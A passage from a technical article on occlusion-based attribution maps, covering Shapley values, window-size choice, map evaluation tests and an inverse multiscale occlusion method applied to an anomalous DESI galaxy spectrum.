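taken over all groups with at least two members in the block. For x₁x₂ there is one group effect, equal to 1, so the sum exceeds the block score by 1. The maximum can be written as x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ when the inputs are 0 or 1. Its group effect is −1, and the sum falls short by 1. Redundancy within a model is thus a kind of interaction, one with a negative sign.

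Positive and negative group effects can occur together. When all five pixels are bright, the line detector's output is the sum of +1 from each of the ten groups of three pixels, −3 from each of the five groups of four, and +6 from the group of five, or 10 − 15 + 6 = 1. Each pixel belongs to six of the groups of three, four of the groups of four and the group of five, so its ablation score is 6 − 12 + 6 = 0. The detector requires three bright pixels together, but any two of the five can be removed without changing its output. Comparing the block's score with its pixels' scores shows only the net result of these two effects.

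If a group has only one member inside the block, m − 1 is zero and the group drops out of the formula. The comparison therefore cannot detect interactions with the rest of the input, even though the block's score includes them in full. Blocks can also be redundant or interact with each other, just as pixels can. If x₁ and x₂ in the product belong to different blocks, each block scores 1 and the scores again add up to twice the total.

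### One removal among many

The Shapley value, mentioned earlier as a way to share credit, avoids counting group effects more than once. Let v(S) be the output when the features in a set S have their real values and all others have their baseline values. With d features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × (v(S with i added) − v(S)),

where the sum runs over every set S of the other features and |S| is the number of features in S. The factor in square brackets is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i in a random order.

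Occlusion measures only one of these differences, the one in which S contains every other feature. Covert and colleagues describe it as an average that puts all its weight on this single difference. The Shapley value gives the same difference a weight of 1/d. With 4,000 pixels, there are 2³⁹⁹⁹ differences, and this one has a weight of 1/4,000.

With two features, the only two comparisons are removing a feature from the full input and adding it to the baseline. Occlusion uses only the first, so it distinguishes the maximum from the product even though both have Shapley values of ½. For the line detector with five bright pixels, both comparisons give 0. Adding a pixel changes the output only when it is the third one added, which happens in a fifth of all orders, so its Shapley value is 1/5.

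Covert and colleagues list several properties that occlusion shares with the Shapley value. For example, a feature that never changes the output scores zero, and two features that always have the same effect get the same score. Of the two methods, only the Shapley value guarantees that the scores add up to the difference between the outputs for the input and the baseline.

Calculating it exactly is impossible for thousands of pixels, but sampling random orders gives an estimate that is correct on average. Sarpong and Commey note that the estimate's variance is inversely proportional to the number of orders. Blocks make sampling practical because they require fewer runs. A hundred random orders need about 400,000 runs for 4,000 pixels but only about 6,300 for 63 blocks.

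### Does independence make occlusion unbiased?

Sarpong and Commey accurately describe occlusion as a Shapley estimate based on a single combination of features. They also say that it is unbiased when the features outside the patch are independent of those inside, and biased otherwise, but their own example of x₁x₂ shows that this condition is wrong.

Let x₁ and x₂ be independent, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. For the input (1, 1) and a baseline of zeros, occluding x₁ gives a score of 1, while the Shapley value of x₁ is ½, as Sarpong and Commey also report. With a fixed baseline, neither score depends on how the features vary together in the data, so independence does not make the scores equal.

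The claim is still false when the fill values come from other examples. The average output is then ½ with one feature replaced and ¼ with both. Occlusion gives 1 − ½ = ½, while the Shapley value is the average of ½ and ¼, or 3/8.

Dependence between features does not necessarily cause a bias. If x₁ and x₂ are exact copies and the model adds them, each scores 1 under both methods. The condition that matters is the absence of interaction between features. Samek and colleagues list single-feature occlusion as equivalent to the Shapley value for linear models and for nonlinear models that add up a separate function of each feature, such as x₁² + √x₂, but not for deep rectifier networks, a common type of neural network.

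Sarpong and Commey point out that when features are independent, filling with values from other examples is equivalent to filling with conditionally plausible values. So if a block is independent of the rest of the input, copying the same block from randomly chosen examples gives an unbiased estimate of its score under conditional removal. Perhaps this was the intended claim. The independence condition would seldom hold for galaxy spectra, where a few latent variables link pixels across the whole wavelength range.

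A block's score equals the sum of its features' Shapley values when the model's output is the sum of one function of the features inside the block and another of those outside. This holds however the features inside interact and whatever the correlations in the data. For both the maximum and the product, a block containing both features scores 1, the sum of their Shapley values of ½ each, whereas their single-feature scores add up to 0 for the maximum and 2 for the product.

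This guarantee doesn't hold when a window covers only part of a group of interacting pixels. Covering all five bright pixels of the line detector gives a score of 1, the sum of their Shapley values. Covering three of them also gives 1, although their Shapley values add up to 3/5. Covering just the other two gives 0 instead of 2/5.

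## Choosing the window size and checking the choice

On the five-pixel line, a three-pixel window reduced the detector's output to zero, while a two-pixel window left it unchanged. Window size can therefore determine whether a map shows a line. A window that is too narrow removes too little of the signal, while one that is too wide includes noise from outside the signal and blurs the signal's position.

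### One window on a noisy line

In a simple example, a model adds up the pixels of an image that contains a line 16 pixels wide. Each line pixel adds 1 to the output, and every pixel in the image adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. If the filling contains neither the line nor the noise, a window's score is the sum of what its W pixels added to the output.

1. The best-placed window covers min(W, 16) line pixels, so the line contributes min(W, 16) to its score.
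2. The variances of independent noise add up, so the noise in the score has a variance of W and a standard deviation of √W.
3. The peak ratio of signal to noise is therefore min(W, 16)/√W.
4. A window touches at least one line pixel at W + 15 positions. Averaging the scores of overlapping windows spreads the line over 2W + 14 pixels.

| Window size | Signal at the peak | Noise | Signal over noise | Window positions that touch the line | Pixels marked after averaging |
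|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 19 | 22 |
| 16 | 16 | 4 | 4 | 31 | 46 |
| 64 | 16 | 8 | 2 | 79 | 142 |

The ratio is highest when the window is as wide as the line. In a spectrum of 4,000 pixels, about 90 window positions exceed twice the noise by chance, so the peaks for windows of 4 and 64 pixels would be hard to pick out. Only about one position in 30,000 exceeds four times the noise by chance. A window half or twice as wide as the line still reaches a ratio of 2.8, so the match need not be exact.

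The noise here is in the spectrum rather than the model, so a peak caused by noise correctly shows what raised this output. The peak is misleading only if an astronomer takes it for a property of the galaxy.

Widening the window to as much as 16 pixels reduces precision less than you would expect from the last two columns, because the highlighted region grows mostly at its faint edges. If each score goes to the pixel at the window's centre, the region above half the peak height stays about 16 pixels wide for windows of 1, 4 and 16 pixels, but grows to about 64 pixels for the widest window.

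The stride also affects the ratio. If 16-pixel windows are placed side by side, two of them may split the line evenly, so that each covers eight of its pixels and the ratio drops from 4 to 2. A stride of 4 keeps the ratio at 3.5 or more.

Real lines are closer to a bell shape, for which the best window is about 1.2 times the width at half height. The best window is therefore 11 pixels for the 9-pixel line in the earlier table and about 180 pixels for the 150-pixel quasar line. Each window reaches only about 30% of the best possible ratio on the other line. One spectrum can contain both lines, which is a reason to combine several window sizes.

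The pathology review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* describes the same two problems for images, that large masks may remove several features at once and that small ones can amplify noise. For the additive model, the wider windows don't need to be run separately, because their scores are sums of the single-pixel scores.

### Models with a threshold

Now suppose there is no noise, and the model outputs 1 if at least 5 of the line's 16 pixels are bright and 0 otherwise. A window has to remove at least 12 line pixels to change the output.

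| Window size | Highest score | Positions with that score | Pixels marked after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 1 | 5 | 16 |
| 16 | 1 | 9 | 24 |
| 64 | 1 | 57 | 120 |

The map stays blank for windows up to 11 pixels wide, with no sign that one more pixel would reveal the line. At 12 pixels it marks exactly the line's 16 pixels, so the best window is narrower than the line. The window would have to cover all 16 pixels if any one bright pixel were enough for the model, but only one pixel if the model needed all 16. The right window size therefore depends on both the line's physical width and how much of the line the model can do without.

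A blank map may mean that the model does not use the line or that the windows are too narrow. Filling the whole line at once is a quick way to tell which. If that changes the output but filling each window separately does not, the windows are too narrow.

### Tennis balls and photographs

Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, demonstrated both faults with two pictures of a tennis ball. One showed a ball 19 pixels wide on a plain background of 224 by 224 pixels, and the other showed a ball 84 pixels wide. They moved a square patch across each picture, using patch widths of 5, 17, 29, 41 and 53 pixels, and recorded the change in the classifier's probability for "tennis ball".

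For the large ball, the maps were blank with patches of 5, 17 and 29 pixels. A 29-pixel patch hides at most about 15% of the ball's disc, and the classifier evidently recognised the ball from the rest. It behaved much like the model with a threshold.

For the small ball, the marked region grew with the patch until it was much larger than the ball, as expected from the earlier count. A patch of side W can touch a 19-pixel ball at up to W + 18 positions in each direction, which is 23 for the smallest patch and 71 for the largest.

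Part of the growth may come from how the maps were drawn. With a stride of 3, the centres of the 53-pixel patches span only about 171 pixels of the image's 224-pixel width. Bansal and colleagues describe stretching the grid of scores to the full size of the image, which would enlarge everything in the grid by about 30% for the 53-pixel patch but only 2% for the 5-pixel patch.

They then used 1,735 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, that all four classifiers labelled correctly. Two of the classifiers were ordinary networks, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. The other two had the same designs but were also trained to withstand small adversarial changes to pixels. The patch size ranged from 5 to 53 pixels in one experiment and from 52 to 54 in the other.

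In the table, similarity compares each map with a reference map of the same photograph and is 1 when the two are identical. The reference map used a 29-pixel patch for the wide range and a 53-pixel patch for the narrow one. Localisation error measures how badly the map locates the main object. The figure after ± is the standard deviation across patch sizes for each photograph, averaged over all photographs.

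| Classifier | Similarity, 52–54 pixels | Localisation error, 52–54 pixels | Similarity, 5–53 pixels | Localisation error, 5–53 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 0.92 | 0.35 ± 0.09 | 0.62 | 0.34 ± 0.22 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.96 | 0.46 ± 0.12 | 0.82 | 0.42 ± 0.28 |
| GoogLeNet, extra training | 0.99 | 0.35 ± 0.04 | 0.65 | 0.33 ± 0.17 |
| ResNet-50, extra training | 0.99 | 0.37 ± 0.07 | 0.69 | 0.35 ± 0.21 |

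A change of one pixel barely altered the maps, but for the two ordinary networks it changed the localisation error by about a quarter of its mean. The paper's text gives about 10% of the mean, which does not match its table. Localisation scores usually depend on where a map crosses some cut-off, so a slight change in the map can add or drop a whole region.

Averages over the dataset show little of the effect of patch size. GoogLeNet's mean error is 0.35 in the narrow range and 0.34 in the wide one, but the spread for a single photograph more than doubles. The spread is the relevant figure for an astronomer with one unusual spectrum.

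The extra training did not make the maps consistently steadier across the wide range. It prepares a network for tiny changes to many pixels, which are unlike the change a grey square makes. For some photographs, no patch size worked. One showed a white fence so large that even a 53-pixel patch produced no significant drop, which left the map almost blank.

### Sizes chosen by eye

Earlier work mostly chose the window size by looking at the resulting maps. Ancona and colleagues covered parts of one photograph with grey squares of several sizes and found that only the larger squares produced maps concentrated on the main subject. They attributed this to the network's nonlinearity, which makes the result depend strongly on how many features are removed at once.

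In the 2016 version of their work, Zintgraf and colleagues varied the patch size on a photograph of an elephant. They expected that removing one pixel would not affect the classification, and were surprised that it did. The single-pixel map traced the animal's outline clearly, but its pattern of positive and negative scores was hard to interpret, so they recommended larger patches for interpreting the signs. They also noted that the maps for different sizes were not averages of one another, as they would be for an additive model. They generally used 10 pixels as a compromise between sharpness and smoothness.

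In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) tried masks of 10, 15, 25, 35, 45 and 90 pixels on a photograph of a cat and a dog. They chose 35 for the same reason that Zintgraf and colleagues had chosen 10, although a 35-pixel mask has 12 times the area. Both choices may have been sensible, since the networks and fillings differed, but a criterion that can lead to either size does not narrow the choice much.

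The choice of window size can also affect how other methods are ranked, because occlusion maps are sometimes used as the standard for judging them. Selvaraju and colleagues used them this way over 2,510 images. The rank correlation with the occlusion maps was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, the gradient-based method they were introducing, and 0.168 for an older method called Guided Backpropagation. Smoothness alone cannot explain Grad-CAM's higher score. A wide mask might favour its coarse 14 by 14 maps by producing an equally smooth reference, but CAM, an earlier method with similarly coarse maps, reached only 0.208. The order of the methods could still change with the mask, and Selvaraju and colleagues report only one correlation for each method.

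Yi, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers*, used patches of 8 pixels throughout because the maps were easy to understand. They noted that the best size varies by image and suggested trying several. They also favoured patches over single pixels because their method replaces pixels with plausible values, and a single pixel is too easy to predict from its neighbours to score highly.

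Choosing a patch size by eye has a more basic weakness. Ancona and colleagues warn that people prefer explanations that match their expectations, which may not be the ones that best reflect the network. If a classifier relied on the background, a patch size that highlighted the elephant would look better but misrepresent how the classifier made its decision.

### Recent choices for signals

A signal recorded over time often has a natural length that the window can match. *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation* (2026) studies models that recognise disturbances in mains electricity. Its window of 64 samples spans one cycle of the 50 Hz supply, and its stride of 8 samples is an eighth of a cycle. Matching the cycle is a better reason for choosing a window size than getting a pleasing map, but not every disturbance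 follows the supply's cycle. If a model relied on a disturbance only 8 samples long, windows starting anywhere in a stretch of 71 samples, more than a full cycle, would overlap it.

The depression study *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* used windows of 50 samples, or a quarter of a second, as a compromise, arguing that much larger windows may hide local patterns and much smaller ones may leave distributed patterns nearly intact. A quarter of a second covers two or three cycles of the brain's alpha rhythm (around 10 Hz), but at most one cycle of the slow delta waves (below 4 Hz). The study found no consistent short-term patterns in time, but because it used only one window size, it is hard to know whether a longer window would have found them.

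Some studies seem to base the window size on the model, and others give no reason for it. *Applicability Evaluation of Selected xAI Methods for Machine Learning Algorithms* (2025) sets 18 consecutive samples of a pulse signal to zero, and 18 appears to be the width of the last filter in two of its three networks. The networks' error rose sharply when the mask reached the start of the pulse and then fell. Butkus, Garzón Gupta and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time*, use a 5-pixel window on images 32 pixels wide without explaining the choice. They report that networks with few layers use evidence spread across the image, while less constrained ones focus on parts such as a dog's face. The window adds the same blur for every network, which makes the comparison fairer, but it could miss a large feature in one network and find a small one in another.

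*SHapley Estimated Explanation (SHEP)* (2025) varied the patch size on simulated machine-fault signals, including their frequency spectra. With small and medium patches, the map separated a component relevant to the fault from an irrelevant one, but with a larger patch it no longer could. The method estimates Shapley values for patches rather than using plain occlusion, but the loss of detail is the same.

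For galaxy spectra, the velocity of the gas can set the window size, as the mains cycle does for electrical signals. Ortiz and Boquien's masks, described earlier, are based on this velocity, so they widen in proportion to wavelength. On DESI's pixels, which are evenly spaced in wavelength, a window with a fixed number of pixels covers a smaller range of velocities at longer wavelengths.

### Deletion and insertion tests

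A common way to check a map is to change pixels in the order it ranks them and track the classifier's output. Bansal and colleagues describe two such tests. The deletion test sets pixels to zero one at a time, starting with the highest score. If the map is good, the output should fall quickly. The insertion test starts from an image of zeros and adds pixels in the same order, so the output should rise quickly. The usual summary is the area under the output curve, which should be small for deletion and large for insertion.

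A deletion test that removes single pixels has a window size of 1, so it can favor that size when used to compare window sizes. Its first step is single-feature ablation, and no map can beat the ablation map at that step, because the ablation map ranks first the pixel that causes the largest drop by itself.

Suppose the output for a 4,000-pixel spectrum has two parts. A 16-pixel line adds 10 if at least five of its pixels are bright, and three pixels far from the line and from each other add 0.5 each. The total is 11.5, and the line accounts for 87% of it.

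Single-feature ablation gives each of the three isolated pixels a score of 0.5 and every other pixel 0. The isolated pixels therefore rank first, and the test orders the tied pixels after them at random. A map made with a 12-pixel window ranks all 16 line pixels first and the isolated pixels next.

| Pixels changed | Deletion, single-pixel map | Deletion, 12-pixel map | Insertion, single-pixel map | Insertion, 12-pixel map |
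|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 11 | 11.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 11.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 10 | 11.5 | 1.5 | 10 |
| 12 | 10 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 10 |
| 19 | 10 | 0 | 1.5 | 11.5 |

For the first 11 deletions, the map that misses the line entirely scores better, so anyone who stopped there would choose a one-pixel window. The result reverses sooner in the insertion test, because adding five pixels is enough to switch the line's contribution on, but 12 must be removed to switch it off. Ancona and colleagues' handwritten zero shows a similar reversal in a real network, where the ablation ranking led only for about the first 20 pixels.

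Deleting 12 neighbouring pixels at each step would put the wider map ahead from the start. It would also favour any map made with a 12-pixel window, so the comparison would still be biased. A fairer comparison uses several step sizes, including some that match none of the maps' window sizes, and shows the whole curve.

Patch size affects the deletion score. For GoogLeNet, Bansal and colleagues report a mean score of 0.15 over patches from 5 to 53 pixels, with a typical standard deviation of 0.06 for a single photograph. A patch size chosen because it scores best might just be the size that suits the test.

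The deletion test also depends on what replaces the deleted pixels. Yi and colleagues ran it twice on 5,000 photographs, once with grey pixels and once with pixels from a network trained to fill holes. Their own method had the lowest score both times, which is better evidence than either result alone. With realistic fillings, the first few deletions test very little because a lone missing pixel gets back almost its original value, just as in conditional removal.

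Deletion tests are still in use. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) applies one to microscope slides, alongside a test based on the known position of tumours. In the position test, a score of 1 means that every tumour patch ranks above every healthy one, and 0.5 is chance. Over 45 slides, occlusion scored 0.625 and the paper's own method scored 0.949, beating occlusion on every slide. In the deletion test, which covered 40 slides, the paper's method had an average advantage of only 0.033. The scales differ, so the two gaps are not directly comparable, but the tests give different impressions of how badly occlusion did. Redundancy may be part of the reason, because covering one of many tumour patches may hardly change the output.

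The repainting test by Cohen, Chefer and Wolf, described earlier, avoids grey holes, but its result still depends on how many pixels change at once.

### Random sets of features

The test for sensitivity-n, Ancona and colleagues' property from earlier, measures how well summed scores correlate with the actual changes in output over random sets of n features, with n running from 1 to about 80% of the features. It does not depend on a ranking. Multiplying every score by the same number does not change the correlation, so a block's score can be either the whole drop or the drop per feature.

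They scattered their sets at random because they assumed nothing about which features were correlated. Such sets are a poor test for a narrow line in a long spectrum. A random set of 16 pixels out of 4,000 contains on average 0.06 pixels of a 16-pixel line. A random set would typically need about 3,000 pixels, or three-quarters of the spectrum, to remove 12 of the line's pixels, and little else would be left. At smaller n, the thresholded model's output would almost never change, so the test could not be used to distinguish a good map from a bad one.

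Removing random runs of neighbouring pixels would fix this. One could make maps with windows of 4, 16 and 64 pixels, then check how well each predicts the effect of removing runs of 10, 30 and 100 pixels. Because these lengths match none of the windows, no map would be tested on the measurements used to make it. The result would still depend on the values that replace the removed pixels.

### Retraining after removal

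All the tests so far run the original model on altered inputs, which may be unlike anything in its training data. The remove-and-retrain test avoids this problem. It replaces the highest-ranked features in every training and test example, trains a new model on the altered data, and measures how far accuracy falls. The new model's training data contains the same kind of replacement values as the test inputs, so those values are no longer unfamiliar. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen features gives a comparison.

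This test has the same drawback as leave-one-covariate-out, because the new model can use whatever information is left. Suppose the 16-pixel line has a brightness and noise of 1 in each pixel, and a model must say whether the line is present in a spectrum, with equal odds. The best model adds up the line pixels and is right 97.7% of the time. If the test uses a correct map to remove 12 of them, a new model can still use the other four and is right 84.1% of the time, so the test detects the loss.

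If the line is three times as bright, accuracy is almost exactly 100% before the removal and 99.9% after it. The map is just as correct as before, but accuracy barely falls. A low score in this test can therefore mean either that the map is wrong or that the signal is strong.

The filling can also reveal the class. If a map marks a broad region in quasars and little in other galaxies, the new model can identify quasars by the filled region itself. Each combination of window size and number of removed pixels also needs a new model, so four window sizes and five amounts of removal would require 20 rounds of training, before any repeats to average out random variation. As with any retraining, the result is only weak evidence about the original model.

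### Planted signals

The most direct check is to add a signal whose position and width are known. For a galaxy spectrum, this could work as follows:

1. Take an ordinary spectrum and record the model's output.
2. Add a line of chosen width, position and brightness. Keep only the cases in which the output clearly changes, since a map cannot show a signal to which the model does not respond.
3. Make a map with each window size.
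4. Record whether the highest score falls on the line, and how wide the marked region is.
5. Repeat the procedure without the line but with fresh noise, to see how high scores rise by chance at each window size.

The last step replaces the additive model's simple √W with the real model's noise. This takes a modest amount of compute. For windows of 4, 16 and 64 pixels, each with a stride of a quarter of the window, a 4,000-pixel spectrum needs about 5,200 runs, and twenty spectra need about 105,000.

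The tennis balls were in effect planted signals, and two pictures were enough to reveal both the blank maps and the enlarged ones. The simulated components in *SHapley Estimated Explanation (SHEP)* served the same purpose. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* also includes synthetic images, with targets 32 pixels wide and a network whose units can each respond to an area 128 pixels wide. Because those widths differ, a map that marks an area about 128 pixels wide would reflect the network's field of view more than the target.

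A planted line tests a window only for similar signals. A window that works on 16-pixel lines may still fail on a 150-pixel quasar line, so the planted widths should cover the range that the real spectra might contain. That range may be unknown for an outlier.

Knowing where the signal is also doesn't guarantee that we know which part of it the model uses. The earlier model that outputs the largest difference in brightness between neighbouring pixels responds only to the edges of a line. A map that marked the two edges and left the middle blank would be correct, but the test would count it as too narrow. Planting a single step in brightness in addition to a complete line would expose this problem, because the model would respond as strongly to the step as to the line.

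## Several window sizes on one anomalous galaxy spectrum

An astronomer looking at an outlier doesn't know in advance whether the unusual part of its spectrum is one pixel wide or a thousand. Shen and Melchior therefore use six window sizes, from 1 to 1,024 pixels. They also reverse the usual procedure by inserting pieces of the outlier into ordinary spectra instead of removing pieces from the outlier. They call the method Inverse Multiscale Occlusion and demonstrate it on one galaxy.

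### A spectrum with two oddities

The spectrum comes from the search for DESI outliers by Liang and colleagues, including Shen and Melchior. Their model estimated a probability density for each of about 250,000 galaxy spectra, and they inspected the 200 least probable by eye. This spectrum, with a log density of −32, ranked fourth and is therefore known as outlier 4.

The first oddity in the spectrum is that its Hα line has two peaks instead of one. The line appears at about 8664 Å because the galaxy's redshift is 0.32. Liang and colleagues explain that outflowing gas, a rotating disc or two black holes about to merge can produce such lines. Images of this galaxy show no obvious merger, which makes it a candidate for a close pair of black holes.

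The second oddity is a calibration fault in the arm of DESI's spectrograph that records the shortest wavelengths. The measured brightness jumps where this arm's range meets the next one's, drops further towards the short-wavelength end, and is negative in places. The fault affects about 2,600 pixels, roughly a third of the spectrum. It cannot have distorted the scale of the Hα line, because Liang and colleagues divide each spectrum by its typical brightness in a wavelength range that, for this galaxy, the faulty arm does not cover.

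Either oddity could explain the low probability. It matters which one the model responded to, because one might be a discovery and the other is a reason to reprocess the data.

### What the standard methods found

Shen and Melchior first tried existing methods, using the log-probability as the output. Removing something odd raises the log-probability, so odd pixels get negative ablation scores.

| Method | Calibration fault | Double-peaked Hα line |
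|---|---|---|
| Three gradient methods | Largely missed | Found |
| Single-pixel ablation | Jump found, gradual drop missed | Found, with its double-peaked shape |
| Occlusion, W = 64 | Not prominent | Region found, but no detail |

The gradient methods were the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients starting from all zeros, and Expected Gradients, which averages over many ordinary spectra as starting points. Expected Gradients gave the least noisy map, but none of the three gave significant scores to the faulty third of the spectrum.

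The 64-pixel window (51 Å) was too wide for the line. Hα and the nitrogen line next to it are only about 33 pixels apart at this redshift, so one window can cover both lines and cannot separate two peaks within one of them.

Single-pixel ablation gave a flat map at rest wavelengths below 4500 Å, where the brightness gradually drops. Shen and Melchior do not explain why. One likely reason is redundancy, since correcting one pixel leaves thousands of faulty ones. Another is the baseline, which they label as zero. If a pixel should have a brightness of 1 but reads −0.2, setting it to zero changes it by only 0.2, whereas setting it to an ordinary galaxy's value of 1 would change it by 1.2. Zeros therefore do little to repair the fault at any window size.

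### Inserting a block into an ordinary spectrum

Inverse Multiscale Occlusion works as follows:

1. Draw a spectrum at random from the dataset, encode it, and let the decoder rebuild it at the outlier's redshift. The result is a baseline, x_b.
2. Record the baseline's log-probability, f(x_b).
3. Replace a block of W pixels in the baseline with the same pixels from the outlier, and run the model again.
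4. Subtract the new log-probability from f(x_b).
5. Repeat for blocks across the whole spectrum and for many baselines, and average the scores over the baselines.
6. Repeat everything for each window size.

A high score means the block makes ordinary spectra less probable. For example, if inserting a block lowers the log density of one baseline from −3 to −9 and of another from −4 to −6, the drops are 6 and 2, and the score is 4. A drop of 4 means the density is about 55 times lower.

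The shift in redshift is essential. Without it, inserting the outlier's pixels around 8664 Å into the spectrum of a galaxy at redshift 0.1, where Hα appears at 7219 Å, would produce a spectrum with two Hα lines. Even blocks from normal galaxies would look odd.

Shen and Melchior insert blocks because an outlier is already unlike the training data, and removing one block usually leaves it that way. In the earlier example with one bell-shaped latent variable, a spectrum at distance r from the centre has an outlier score of r²/2. Suppose an outlier has two oddities, and each moves it 4 units from the centre in the same direction. The outlier is then at distance 8, with a score of 32.

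Removing one oddity moves the outlier from 8 to 4 units from the centre, and inserting one into an average spectrum moves that spectrum from 0 to 4. If the detector's roughly 175,000 training spectra followed this distribution, about 11 would be more than 4 units from the centre, and almost certainly none would be beyond 8. Removal therefore depends on a probability the model must extrapolate far beyond its training data, while insertion stays within or near that data.

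Removal also gives each oddity a different score from insertion, 32 − 8 = 24 rather than 8. The two oddities together account for 32, so the removal scores, which sum to 48, overstate their total effect, and the insertion scores, which sum to 16, understate it. If the oddities moved two independent latent variables instead, both procedures would give the same scores.

Insertion protects less as the window grows because it replaces more of the baseline. A 64-pixel block leaves 99% of the baseline's pixels unchanged and a 1,024-pixel block leaves 87%, while a block as wide as the spectrum would turn the baseline into the outlier. A high score also means, by definition, that the model assigns the altered spectrum a low probability, so its exact value should be treated with the same caution as an outlier's score.

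A block can also score highly without being unusual. The baselines are the model's own smooth reconstructions, but the inserted block has the noise of a real observation. If a block from an ordinary blue galaxy is inserted into a red one, the brightness will also jump at both ends. Averaging over baselines reduces the influence of any one mismatch but does not remove the effect. One could measure this effect by making the same map for, say, 100 ordinary spectra and checking how high their scores go. Shen and Melchior do not report such a comparison.

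### Redundant oddities and odd combinations

In the earlier maximum and product models, each input can represent an oddity that is present (1) or absent (0), and the output can represent an outlier score. With this interpretation, the models show what we gain and lose by using insertion.

When the score is the maximum over the two oddities, either one is enough to flag the spectrum. Removing them one at a time therefore misses both, while inserting them one at a time finds each. This could well apply to outlier 4, if the calibration fault and the double-peaked line were each enough to flag it.

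In the product, only the combination is unusual, so removing either part has an effect but inserting either one alone has none. A real example might be a very dusty galaxy, because dust dims the Hβ line at 4861 Å much more than Hα. Bright Hα and faint Hβ are each common but rarely occur together. Inserting this galaxy's bright Hα into a baseline with faint Hβ would lower the probability, but so would inserting bright Hα from a normal galaxy, so the map would not show what was special about this one. Even the widest window, at 1,024 pixels, could not cover both lines, which are about 2,800 pixels apart at outlier 4's redshift.

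Insertion also changes the required window size. If a line has L pixels and the model needs k of them, a window must cover L − k + 1 line pixels to remove the signal and k to insert it. The earlier model needed 5 of 16 pixels, so the window must cover 12 for removal and 5 for insertion. If a model needs all 16, covering 1 is enough for removal, but insertion takes all 16.

The two procedures fail in opposite cases, so it makes sense to run both. *SHapley Estimated Explanation (SHEP)* does this for machine vibrations and averages the two scores for each patch. In a simulation, the removal score responded to the vibration typical of the fault that was present, and the insertion score responded to the absence of a vibration typical of a different fault. With two features, the average is the Shapley value, which is the same for the maximum and the product. With d patches, the removal and insertion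 comparisons make up only 2/d of the Shapley value's weight, and their average can miss a signal entirely, as it does with single pixels in the five-pixel line detector. Reporting the two scores separately is therefore more informative than averaging them.

Some independent evidence favours insertion for anomalies. *Sequential Feature Explanations for Anomaly Detection* (Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues, 2015) compared two ways of ranking an anomaly's features. One ranked them by how improbable they looked on their own, which resembles insertion, and the other by how much more normal the example looked without them. A simulated analyst then saw the features one at a time, in ranked order, until it recognised the anomaly. Over more than 10,000 test problems made from seven datasets, the first approach was significantly better on four datasets and never significantly worse.

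The detector in that study could calculate the probability of any subset of features exactly, without replacement values, so insertion's advantage can't have come from avoiding strange inputs, which is Shen and Melchior's main argument for it. Siddiqui and colleagues suggest that removal gave a weaker signal when choosing the first few features, as one would expect with redundant features. But their test may favour insertion, because the analyst also starts with no features and adds them. The seven datasets also had only 3 to 11 features each, far fewer than a spectrum.

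### What each window size showed

The table gives the results for outlier 4, with the width of each window in ångströms as observed and in velocity at Hα.

| Window size | Width in Å | Width in km/s at Hα | What the map showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 28 | Two clear peaks, one on each side of Hα's normal position |
| 4 | 3.2 | 110 | The same two peaks |
| 16 | 13 | 440 | The jump between the spectrograph arms |
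| 64 | 51 | 1,800 | The same jump |
| 256 and 1,024 | 205 and 819 | 7,100 and 28,000 | The gradual drop towards short wavelengths |

No single size showed all three structures clearly, which is the study's best argument for using several. Wide windows don't resolve the double peak because they cover both peaks at once. The gradual drop appears only in wide windows, probably because each pixel's deviation is too small to matter alone. The widest window covers only about 40% of the faulty arm, but that is evidently enough to make an ordinary spectrum look strange.

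Not all of the improvement comes from using several window sizes. With a 64-pixel window, standard occlusion did not show the calibration fault prominently, but inverse occlusion showed the jump.

Shen and Melchior credit insertion for the anomalies showing up as much more distinct peaks in their one-pixel map than in single-pixel ablation, and call this "a clear demonstration of the benefit of the inverted occlusion method". But ablation also replaced pixels with zeros, whereas the inverse method used reconstructed galaxies at the right redshift and averaged over many of them. Any of these differences could have made the peaks clearer. A fair comparison would repeat the ablation with the same set of galaxies as replacements, so that only the direction differed.

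### Sliding windows or separate blocks

The paper's text and pseudocode describe the procedure differently. In the text, a window slides across the whole spectrum, and each score is assigned to the pixel at the window's centre. In the pseudocode, Shen and Melchior split the spectrum into adjacent blocks, divide each block's score by the block's length, and assign the result to every pixel in the block.

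For the 7,781 pixels of a DESI spectrum, the six window sizes need 10,375 altered spectra per baseline with separate blocks and 45,327 with a sliding window. With 100 baselines, that is about 1 million model runs for separate blocks and 4.5 million for a sliding window.

The choice between a sliding window and separate blocks can also affect what the map shows. Suppose a model responds only to a complete 16-pixel line. A 16-pixel window that slides one pixel at a time will cover the line exactly at one position. A separate block will cover it only if the line starts where a block starts, which is a 1 in 16 chance. This is much less of a problem for a model that responds to only 5 of the 16 pixels, because even if a boundary splits the line in half, each block contains 8.

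Dividing by window length changes the comparison between window sizes, as it does in ordinary occlusion. A total drop of 6 stays 6 for a single pixel but becomes 0.006 for a 1,024-pixel block, so a reader needs to know whether a map shows total or per-pixel scores.

### Combining the window sizes

Six maps for every outlier are a lot to look at, so Shen and Melchior also combine them into one. At each pixel, they take the average score over the baselines for each window size, IMO_W, and its variance over the baselines, σ_W². The combined score is

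IMO = Σ_W (IMO_W / σ_W²) / Σ_W (1 / σ_W²).

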